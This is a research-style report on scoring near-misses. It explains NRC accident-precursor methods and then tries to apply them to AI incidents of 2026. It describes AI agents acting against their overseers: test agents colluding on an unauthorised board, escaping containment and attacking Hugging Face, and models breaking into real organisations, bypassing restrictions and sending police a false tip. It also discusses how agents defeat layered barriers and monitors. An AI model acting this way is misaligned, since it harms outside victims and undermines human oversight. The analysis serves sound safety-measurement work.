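# Scoring AI near-misses without a validated risk model, and using the scores to check safety-culture measures

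## What is a near-miss score, and how does the nuclear industry compute it?

A near-miss is an event that caused no catastrophic harm but removed some of the safeguards against it. A near-miss score is a number or grade for how likely the event was to end in that harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has calculated such scores for decades using a mathematical model of each plant. Companies that develop advanced AI systems also have near-misses, and one proposed use of scoring them is to check whether measures of a company's safety culture are any good.

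Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation acts when safety conflicts with other goals. A culture measure is a survey, an interview rating or a behavioural indicator (such as the share of reported faults that staff fix on time) meant to show how seriously an organisation treats safety. To check such a measure, we need a criterion, a separate variable that the measure should predict. For example, employers check an aptitude test against later job performance. If high scorers do the job no better than low scorers, the test is measuring something other than aptitude for that job.

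As of October 2026, no AI catastrophe has occurred. Every AI developer therefore has the same accident count, zero, and no measure of safety culture can correlate with it. Near-misses are more common, so they could be used instead. A simple count would give a trivial lapse the same weight as an event that stopped one step short of disaster, so the proposal is to score each near-miss and check the culture measures against the scores. No one is known to have validated such a scoring programme for AI. Other industries grade near-misses with schemes that need no plant model, but only the nuclear programme assigns each event a probability.

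### From event report to precursor

NRC's scores come from its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which began in 1979. In 1975, NRC had published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which estimated the chance of a severe reactor accident by tracing possible sequences of failures and assigning probabilities to them. A review panel, the Lewis Committee, reported on the study in 1978. It recommended that NRC make more use of operating data, and that when part of a dangerous sequence occurred at a real plant, analysts put it through the same kind of calculation and have peers review the result. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which damaged a reactor core, NRC's special inquiry concluded that both the industry and the regulator had to evaluate operating experience systematically. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the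 programme to the committee's and the inquiry's reports. *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021), a history of the agency's use of risk models, also marks the accident as the start of a new period.

Scoring starts with the licensee event report, which federal rules require a plant's operator (the licensee) to file after certain failures and shutdowns. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, checks each report against a list of qualitative criteria. A report goes forward if the reactor shut down unexpectedly and something else went wrong, such as control rods failing to insert. It also goes forward if the event was of a type that can start an accident (a loss of outside power, a broken steam line), if a safety system lost its function, or if the licensee calculated a risk above the programme's threshold. Reviewers also send forward any other event that, in their experience, could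 have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85% of reports.

An analyst then reviews the remaining events and rules out many of these too. A quick calculation using pessimistic assumptions often shows that an event falls below the threshold, and sometimes no calculation is needed because the degraded equipment could still have done its job.

Events that survive screening get a detailed analysis with a SPAR (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk) model. Each SPAR model is specific to a plant, since plants differ in how many pumps, generators and cooling systems they have. The model is built around a set of event trees. An event tree is a diagram that starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, and branches on whether each safeguard in turn succeeds or fails, with a probability for each branch. Every path ends either in a safe state or in core damage, meaning fuel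 damage bad enough that the radioactive material released from it could seriously affect public health if it escaped. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to find the probability of that path. The branch probabilities come from separate diagrams called fault trees, which show how failures of smaller parts can make a safeguard fail. For example, a cooling system fails if its pump doesn't start, a valve sticks, or the electricity is off.

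To score an event, the analyst changes the model to match the plant's condition that day. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1, while equipment that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing, because the aim is to learn how much luck the outcome involved. In the first run, the analyst gives the crew no credit for repairs or improvisation. The analyst then adjusts the model for what the operators could realistically have recovered and solves it again. Next, the analyst checks the logic of the trees and tests how much changing the doubtful assumptions affects the result. A second analyst and a branch chief review every evaluation, and the licensee gets 30 days to comment on any result above the threshold. The NRC publishes the detailed analyses, including those with results below the threshold.

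Computing the score involves more judgement than a reader might expect from its decimal places. According to the NRC, most SPAR models still leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so the lead analyst makes a qualitative or semi-quantitative estimate of those risks from whatever other studies exist. All the models have included earthquakes only since the end of 2017, and high winds only since 2020.

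### Two kinds of event, two probabilities

Which probability the analyst calculates depends on whether anything actually started.

If an initiating event occurred, such as a reactor trip or a loss of outside power, the score is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage, given what had already failed. The score does not depend on how often such events happen, because this one did happen.

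If no initiating event occurred but equipment was broken or unavailable for some time, the event is a degraded condition, and its score is the increase in core damage probability over that time. For example, a plant might have run for three months with less protection than its designers intended, and an initiating event could have occurred on any day of that period. When a reactor trip coincides with degraded equipment, the analyst calculates both figures and the programme keeps the higher one.

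An event with a score of 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) or more is, in general, an accident precursor, meaning a near-miss that a formal programme has scored and found above a stated risk level. NRC's public page, *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, calls a precursor "important" from 10⁻⁴ and "significant" from 10⁻³. Significant precursors are rare and feed into reports to Congress. The latest entry on NRC's list of July 2024 dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have a badly degraded reactor vessel head, an emergency sump that might have clogged and injection pumps that might not have worked. The event scored 6 × 10⁻³. Three Mile Island isn't on the list because core damage actually happened there.

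The threshold for initiating events can vary by plant. Analysts first calculate the conditional probability of core damage if the plant permanently lost its normal feedwater and condenser cooling with all safety equipment intact. If that probability exceeds 10⁻⁶, it becomes the plant's threshold. This rule keeps ordinary reactor trips out of the statistics, but it can also exclude an event that scores higher than one counted at another plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire tripped the Waterford reactor in Louisiana. Analysts put the event's score at 6 × 10⁻⁶, but it did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Four months later a loss of outside power at South Texas Unit 1 scored 4 × 10⁻⁶ and did count. Precursor counts are therefore less reliable than scores for comparing sites.

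### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, and a real SPAR model has far more branches. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails 2% of the time, independently of the other. If both fail, the crew has a 10% chance of failing to restore power before the core overheats. One generator then turns out to have been broken for 92 days.

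| State of the plant | Losses of power per year | First diesel fails | Second diesel fails | Power not restored | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both diesels available | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| First diesel broken | 0.03 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The broken diesel raises the annual rate by 5.88 × 10⁻⁵. The plant was in that state for 92 days, so the increase in core damage probability is 5.88 × 10⁻⁵ × 92/365, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The fault had no visible consequence, but this increase is about fifteen times the precursor threshold.

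Now suppose that outside power had failed on one of those 92 days and the second diesel had started normally. This would be an initiating event, so 1 replaces the 0.03 and the conditional core damage probability is 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻³, a significant precursor. With both diesels in order, the same loss of power would have scored 4 × 10⁻⁵. Catawba Unit 2 in South Carolina had a real event of the more serious type in February 1996, when a storm cut outside power while the emergency diesel supply was impaired, and one safety bus had no power for almost two and a half hours. That event also scored 2 × 10⁻³, though the match with the invented plant is a coincidence.

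Overlapping faults matter even more. NRC calls these "windowed" events, and analysts search a plant's other reports for them. If the second diesel had been in maintenance for five of the 92 days, those five days would have added about 4 × 10⁻⁵, more than the other 87 combined, because only restoring power could then have kept a blackout from leading to core damage.

The example also shows how sensitive a score is to its assumptions. If the crew fail to restore power in 5% of cases rather than 10%, the result halves to about 7 × 10⁻⁶. If the two diesels share a defect, so that the second fails 10% of the time once the first has failed, the result rises to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. Two competent analysts could easily disagree by this much on either assumption. The assumption that the diesels fail independently needs particular care, because a botched maintenance procedure rarely affects only one machine.

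### One year of scores and one diesel generator

The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026, so the programme is still running. In *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) counts 165 licensee event reports for 2024, of which 141 were eliminated in the first screening. The remaining 24 led to nine precursors, two of them from one report of a fault that affected two reactors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection rather than an event report. All ten were well below the significant level.

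Most of the ten precursors of 2024 were scored with a range instead of a single number. When NRC inspectors find that a licensee did something wrong, a sister programme, the Significance Determination Process, rates the fault by colour, and the precursor programme accepts that colour where it can. White stands for an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, Yellow for one between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and Red for 10⁻⁴ or more. Eight of the ten were handled this way, and seven of those had a White rating when the report appeared. The other two had independent analyses, both for events at South Texas Unit 1: the loss of power, and a pressure relief valve that would not open. *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (Hunter, 2025) later confirmed the preliminary value of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the valve failure.

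A colour rating exists only if an inspector has first judged that the licensee performed badly. That judgement is close to what a safety-culture measure is supposed to capture, so using the scores as a criterion to check that measure introduces a fault known as criterion contamination. Over the ten years to 2024, 51% of precursors came from these findings of poor performance.

A diesel failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee shows why the independent route is worth having. On 19 September 2023, operators were running emergency diesel generator 1B for a scheduled 24-hour test. About four and a half hours in, alarms went off and the generator failed the test. NRC inspectors preliminarily blamed inadequate procedures for maintaining the exhaust valves and rated the finding above Green, the lowest colour. After reviewing the licensee's own evaluation, NRC concluded that there had been no performance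 deficiency. It found only a minor violation over maintenance instructions, which it could not directly connect with the failure.

With the finding gone, there would be no final colour rating, but the diesel generator had still failed. An analyst therefore ran the event through the SPAR models. *Failure of Emergency Diesel Generator '1B' During Testing* (Hunter, 2025) reports an increase in core damage probability of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for Unit 1 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Unit 2. The failure counted as a precursor at both reactors, regardless of whether anyone was at fault. The analyst finished the work in January 2025, sixteen months after the test.

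Hunter reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. There is no statistically significant trend in how often they occur. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. If a researcher added up each plant's scores and compared the totals with a culture survey, the result would depend mostly on the culture at the sites of those two events.

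### What "validated" means for a nuclear risk model

The scores depend on plant models that are validated only in a narrow sense. Engineers have checked the parts of each model against operating data and reviewed its structure, but nobody has closely checked the final output, the frequency of core damage, because core damage is too rare.

The parts of the risk models have been checked fairly well against operating records. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes NRC studies that compared the recorded performance of components with the failure rates in earlier risk models and found general agreement. For whole safety systems, the recorded and modelled reliabilities were reasonably consistent in four of the five types compared, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Early modellers' guesses at the frequency of some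 initiating events turned out to be too high. Analysts are still updating such estimates. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) revisits the record behind the first number in the illustration above, and Idaho National Laboratory does similar work on how often emergency diesels fail to start or keep running.

The structure of the trees is harder to check, since data can't reveal a branch that analysts left out. WASH-1400 gave only a cursory analysis of fire risk. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led analysts to build detailed fire models. A French study later showed that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as likely at low power or shutdown as at full power, and modellers added those states too. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, critics complained that the risk models had not predicted it. George Apostolakis, then an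 NRC commissioner, thought the critics misunderstood what such models are, and he started the project that produced the report by Siu and colleagues. He may be right that a risk model doesn't forecast particular accidents, but Browns Ferry shows that important accident paths can be missing or poorly modelled until something happens. Peer review is unlikely to catch an omission that the whole profession shares.

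The historical check on core damage frequency is to divide the number of accidents by the years that reactors have operated. Siu and colleagues collect several such estimates, by Cochran, by Kaiser, by Gallucci, and by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, and compare them with the frequencies that risk models give for 61 American reactors.

| Basis | Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Core damage per reactor-year |
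|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011), power reactors worldwide | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran (2011), only boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Cochran (2012), worldwide, doubtful cases removed | 6 | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), worldwide, worst accidents only | 4 | 14,500 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| American light-water reactors | 1 | about 3,840 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
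| Risk models of 61 American reactors | none | none | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Kaiser, who treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as one event, also gets 2 × 10⁻⁴. The American models average about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the historical figures are four to forty times as high.

The dispute is over which reactors to count. Dividing accidents by reactor-years makes sense only if the reactors are exchangeable, meaning that each is as likely as any other to have an accident and that none has changed over time. Siu and colleagues reject that assumption because designs, sites, operating procedures and regulators differ, and plants have made many changes since Three Mile Island. Within the United States alone, modelled accident frequencies vary by more than a factor of ten. Their argument is strong for Chernobyl, whose design has no counterpart among American power plants. It is weaker for Fukushima, whose reactors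 belonged to a family that also operates in the United States and differed mainly in things like the site, the flood hazard and the location of the diesel generators. Their affiliation also matters, because they worked for the agency whose models were being criticized, though they do grant that modellers should re-examine their practices when the models differ greatly from the accident record.

The American record alone can't settle the question. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, 3,840 reactor-years should produce about 0.2 accidents, and the chance of at least one is roughly 17%. At about 10⁻⁴, the higher frequency that the models gave in the 1990s, the chance is about a third. One accident is therefore consistent with the modellers' account. It is also consistent with the critics' account, since the 90% range that Siu and colleagues calculate from the American record runs from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8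 × 10⁻⁴. The worldwide record fits the models less well. If the average American figure applied everywhere, 15,400 reactor-years should have produced fewer than one accident. Cochran counts six, or four if Fukushima is treated as a single event. Either the world's reactors have been much more dangerous than the American models imply for American reactors, or the models are too optimistic, or both are partly true.

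The models' error bars don't cover the gap. In the full studies of the 1980s, the top of the stated range was typically at least ten times the bottom. Those ranges mostly reflect uncertainty in the inputs. They leave out the possibility that the model is wrong, and anything outside its scope, such as sabotage.

A near-miss score avoids part of this problem. A conditional core damage probability doesn't depend on how often the initiating event occurs, and an increase in core damage probability is a difference between two runs of one model, so some errors cancel. Siu and colleagues make the same point about changes in core damage frequency. But scores computed with a model can't be used to validate it. An early NRC precursor report derived an industry-wide frequency of severe core damage from scored events, and Gallucci's estimates also use precursor scores. These figures reflect which failures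 have happened and how often, but the probability that those failures lead to core damage still comes from the event trees. A branch missing from the trees would be missing from both the model's estimate and the score-based estimate used to check it.

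## Why can the nuclear calculation not be repeated for AI?

An NRC analyst scores an event by starting from a finished model of the plant and changing only the numbers that the event affected. The AI counterpart would be a conditional-catastrophe score, a number or grade for how likely a near-miss was to end in a stated catastrophe. To compute one the same way, an analyst would first have to draw the event tree. Trying this on a well-documented case shows where the method fails.

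### What counts as an AI near-miss

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise when companies train or test AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, and two that deal with security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices apply to agents that exist today, although the agencies write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". A recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

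A summary in the National Law Review gives the agencies' two main definitions. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid in a web page.

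The agencies look at how close an event came to being an incident, whereas a near-miss score measures how close it came to catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers and does little damage has caused an SI control incident, but the event is scored as a near-miss. An agent that looks for a way out of its test environment and finds none may have caused an SI control near-miss without weakening any safeguard.

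A narrower kind of definition excludes any event that a purpose-built safeguard stopped. An agent's failed attempt to reach the internet is not a near-miss if a network filter blocked it, but it counts as one if it failed only because a server happened to be down, since luck prevented the harm. This definition is more practical because a busy filter may block thousands of trivial attempts a day, and none of them would need recording.

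The exclusion is a problem for scoring, though. When a safeguard worked, NRC analysts still assign it its ordinary chance of failing, because it might not have worked. Their method would give a high score to an event that the last of five safeguards stopped, while the narrower definition would exclude it. Blocked attempts are also needed to calculate how reliable a filter is, since we can't tell whether three failures is good or bad without knowing how often the filter succeeded. The agencies' definition is broad enough to include such cases, and one of their practices is to preserve an agent's rejected actions as far as an investigation needs them.

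### The Hugging Face breach as an event tree

Hugging Face runs a widely used website where developers share AI models and data. Its systems were attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. In August OpenAI published its account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on the same day.

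METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the investigations of the breach and similar incidents were voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions open.

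Suppose an analyst takes the agents' first uninstructed action as the initiating event and draws five branches after it.

| Branch | July 2026 | Measured probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave the test environment | They did | None known |
| The developer detects them in time | OpenAI traced the attack a week after it ended | None known |
| Agents reach an outside system | They did | Only a rough share of publicised cases |
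| Agents use the access for serious harm | They apparently wanted to understand the scoring | None known outside simulations |
| The developer and the victim recover | OpenAI moved to contain the agents | None known |

The figures for the first branch, 700 out of 1,200 agents (58%), don't give a rate, because a rate needs separate trials and these agents were in contact with one another. If one agent finds a way out and tells the others, 700 departures are closer to one event than to 700. Estimating how often agents leave would take many separate tests, most of them presumably uneventful.

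Detection is even harder to estimate from public cases, because a case becomes public only after somebody has detected it. The public record will therefore always make detection look better than it is. The public cases do show delays. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May that involved its Gemini model.

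The only figure for the third branch comes from the same executive. He counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and puts the true number of documented cases above 80. About half reached somebody outside the company. That share is probably too high to use in a tree, because developers have more reason to disclose a case when there is an outside victim to notify. The executive also sells security services and compiled the tally himself.

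For the fourth branch, the UK AI Security Institute has measured how often certain models carry out attacks that nobody requested, but in a simulation with safeguards switched off. The last branch, recovery, has the least evidence. The chance of recovery depends on what the agents have done by then, which the tree doesn't yet specify.

We can still try to follow the nuclear procedure. A barrier is any safeguard, technical or human, that could have stopped the event from going further. The first three barriers failed, so each gets a failure probability of 1. The score then depends on the chance that agents with this access would have used it for something catastrophic and the chance that nobody could have stopped them in time. All the values in this example are invented. One analyst might choose 1 in 100 and 1 in 2, which gives 5 × 10⁻³. Another might choose 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20, which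 gives 5 × 10⁻⁷. By the NRC's thresholds, the first result is a significant precursor and the second is not a precursor, and no existing data could show that either analyst is wrong.

### The other cases of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one model released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. TechRadar attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner. The test machines had a live internet connection, but the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

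This resembles what the NRC calls a degraded condition. To score it, an analyst would need the number of tests that ran on the connected machines and the chance that each would lead to a serious break-in. The NRC has the equivalent numbers for a diesel generator outage, because it knows how long the generator was out of service and how often plants lose outside power.

The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes more cases, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. The four types of behaviour included exploiting basic software flaws to run commands, submitting forms that the model should have left alone, and bypassing restrictions on certain public data. Some cases involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, claiming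 to recall seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic told the police only in October, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and rated them as less severe than some of its earlier incidents.

Anthropic may well be right about the impact, and the affected agencies need to know it, but a near-miss score is meant to measure how much protection remained, regardless of impact. The broken diesel generator in the earlier illustration had no impact and scored fifteen times the precursor threshold. An analyst who treated the police tip the same way would care less about the tip than about the 72 days for which, according to TechRadar, it went undetected, because the monitoring that should have caught it might have missed something worse in that time. If developers grade their near-misses by actual harm, almost all of them will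 get the lowest grade, and the grades will be a poor measure of how much protection remained.

Meta is the fourth company on TechRadar's list. Differences between the four companies' disclosures may reflect how hard each one looked as much as how its agents behaved. Anthropic found its October cases in late September, more than two months after the police tip.

### What the tree lacks

The tree for AI has no agreed end state. The NRC's plant models (the SPAR models) use core damage, which works well because engineers can recognise it and it comes before the harm people fear most, the release of radioactive material to the public. Proposed end states for AI are much looser. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which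 human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Hugging Face breach arguably meets this definition already, in which case its score is 1. If the end state is instead the death of a million people, its score is presumably tiny.

A closer counterpart of core damage might be a copy of a model running where its developer can't shut it down. Investigators could recognise this state, and it would come before any catastrophe it led to. The three US agencies identify the copying of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the unmonitored running of a model as channels of particular concern. But this end state would cover only some of the catastrophes people worry about. It has little to do with a model that helps somebody make a weapon, for example. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues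 (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review of the field, point out that a single AI risk may have no dominant harmful scenario, only a family of interacting scenarios.

No one has a complete list of initiating events for AI. Nuclear engineers can work through a plant's systems and ask what would happen if each one failed, but they still underestimated fire until the accident at Browns Ferry. AI agents can act in more ways than a pump can fail. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside computer security include moving physical machinery without permission, contacting outside parties and making financial transactions. Past cases are of limited help because incident databases rely heavily on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues warn that these databases may over-represent events that attracted attention, rather than the most likely or most severe. They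 also can't include events that have no precedent. An event tree drawn in June 2026 for a single agent escaping from its test would have had no branch for hundreds of agents organising on a message board.

The calculation also needs data for each branch. The NRC can look up how often diesel generators fail to start because operators have been starting them and recording the result for decades. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on how well AI safeguards work as severely limited, since many safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. Developers do test their safeguards, for instance by paying people to attack them, but this only measures how often those attackers succeed under those conditions. An agent in a real incident may be better or worse at it. Investigators can't always get the missing data after an incident either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST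 Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

Even a perfect list of failures would not give a failure rate, which also requires a count of exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of such a count the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be detecting more failures, reporting more of them, or using twice as much AI. Self-driving cars are the exception, since regulators know how many miles are driven and can compare crashes per million miles. In medicine, by contrast, one could count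 every output of an AI system, every clinical decision it informed, or every patient visit during which it was running, and each choice gives a different rate.

The same choice arises with agents. OpenAI's testing in July 2026 could be counted as one test or as 1,200. If a developer records five escapes from test environments, the escape rate is one in a thousand when divided by 5,000 tests, but one in a million when divided by five million agent sessions.

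A conditional score doesn't need the frequency of the initiating event, but the remaining branches are also rates, and each needs its own count of attempts. Outsiders rarely see those counts, and they can't rely on seeing the failures either. GovAI notes that California officials judged the Hugging Face breach to be below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near-misses and specify what data developers must keep. Such rules would help outsiders list failures, but would help them count attempts only if the data included uneventful runs.

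### When one failure makes the next more likely

Even if we had all these numbers, multiplying them would give the wrong answer if the barriers weren't independent. Suppose a system has three barriers, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But if an agent that gets past the first barrier has a 50% chance of getting past each of the other two, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is 25 times as high.

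A developer who tested each barrier separately would record a 10% failure rate for all three in both cases, and might reasonably multiply the rates. In the dependent case, the second barrier fails half the time against agents that beat the first and about 5.6% of the time against the rest, which still averages 10%. Only a test of all three barriers together can distinguish the two cases. In 400 such trials, we'd expect ten complete failures if the barriers were dependent and probably none if they were independent.

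The error from assuming that barriers fail independently carries over in full to a near-miss score. If an agent passed the first barrier and the second one stopped it, the score is the chance that the second and third would both have failed. That is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if we assume independence and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if we don't, so the safety margin looks comfortable only if we assume independence.

Nuclear plants have the same problem, as with the two diesel generators in the earlier illustration that shared a defect, but there are reasons to expect it to be worse for AI. Unlike a faulty generator, an agent that has got past one barrier may actively try to get past the next, and the skill that helped with the first will often help again. In July 2026 the agents could also pass on what they had learned. Some barriers are AI models that monitor the agent, and they may share its weaknesses if they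 come from the same model family.

The agencies address this possibility in their ten practices. They advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, to keep monitoring systems and logs out of the agents' reach, and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. If investigators use AI to check the facts of an incident, the agencies want them to use models from outside the family that caused it. These practices should make the barriers less dependent on one another, but nobody has measured that effect either.

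### Attempts to build the missing model

Researchers were drawing fault trees for AI catastrophe well before the incidents of 2026. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents one for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The tree works backwards from the catastrophe to the events and conditions that could combine to cause it. Barrett and Baum took the structure from the existing literature and added points at which people could intervene. They offered the model as a foundation for quantitative work, so it lists things that somebody would have to estimate but doesn't supply measured probabilities for them.

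*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to transfer the nuclear method. Assessors go through a list of a system's abilities, knowledge and means of action, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm. They use event trees to reason forwards from the system and fault trees to reason backwards from the harm. Each scenario becomes a chain of conditional probabilities. In one simplified example, these are the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Assessors must also write down their evidence and assumptions, so that critics can find the step they disagree with.

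The chain has the same form as a path through a SPAR model, but most of its numbers come from a different kind of source. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihoods in nine broad bands, from better than one in ten down to less than one in a trillion, because they think exact probabilities would be falsely precise for events without precedent. Assessors choose a band with the help of test results where these exist. For example, if attackers in a test got past a filter 30% of the time, the assessor would treat that as partial evidence for one step. Without test results, assessors rely on theory, comparison and their own judgement.

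Giving probabilities as wide ranges makes events hard to compare. If the probability of each of three steps could lie anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1, their product could lie anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1. The method is also designed to be cautious. When assessors on a team still disagree after discussion, the highest estimate goes into the result, and the summary for each group of abilities reports the worst scenario rather than an average. That's sensible for deciding whether to release a system, but it's a drawback in a criterion for checking a culture measure, because a developer with more assessors, or more pessimistic ones, would tend to get worse scores for the same events.

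The framework also assesses a whole AI system over a period of time, whereas an NRC analyst scores a single event. An analyst could adapt it by setting the probability of each step that had already happened to 1, but the remaining steps would be the ones with the least evidence. The tool was a spreadsheet in an early test version when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. They doubt that standard fault trees are enough, since an AI system can fail in ways its assessors did not include in the tree. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

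Other researchers do not estimate probabilities. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other hazardous industries. Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system, then examine how each control action could become unsafe. STPA can find causes that a less structured search would miss, including organisational ones such as pressure to finish a project, so it could help with the list of initiating events. It produces a set of scenarios but does not show which are a thousand times more likely than others.

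Ziosi and colleagues reviewed AI risk modelling in 2026 and judged it nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. They list as an open problem how to make the models comprehensive and capture how risks depend on one another, especially where there is little historical data. But they also describe one more quantitative approach, which divides a scenario into a sequence of events, estimates how each would go without AI, uses test results as a proxy for the difference AI makes, and combines the estimates statistically. Experts can supply values that the tests don't. Researchers have used this approach to build nine models of cyberattack risk.

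In a typical scenario in this work, criminals use AI to write convincing emails and malicious software for extortion. People have committed that kind of crime for years, so the record of how it goes without AI can serve as a baseline. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were different because nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and there is no earlier record of such incidents without AI.

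## How do other industries score near-misses without a full risk model?

Most organisations that grade near-misses have no models comparable to the NRC's plant models. Their analysts judge how bad the event could have become and which safeguards were still in place, then look up the grade in a table. This doesn't require a complete event tree or a failure rate for every branch, so these schemes are obvious candidates for scoring AI near-misses.

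### Counting the safety layers that remain

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it so that governments could tell the public how serious an event was. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and an event with no safety significance gets Level 0. Chernobyl is Level 7 and Three Mile Island is Level 5. The designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

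Near-misses come under "defence in depth", the practice of putting several safeguards between a hazard and the people it could harm. Since no harm occurred, they can't rate above Level 3. The manual has one procedure for operating reactors, another for transport and radiation sources, and a third, the "safety layers approach", for shut-down reactors and most other facilities. This last one is the easiest to transfer to another industry.

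The analyst first works out the worst outcome that was physically possible at that kind of facility if every relevant safeguard had failed, and places it in one of three bands. The analyst then counts the independent safety layers that remained to prevent that outcome. A layer can be a physical barrier, an automatic system or a procedure, but the IAEA generally expects it to fail only about once in every 100 times it is needed. The band and the number of remaining layers together determine a basic rating.

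| Safety layers remaining | Worst case at Levels 5–7 | Worst case at Levels 3–4 | Worst case at Levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

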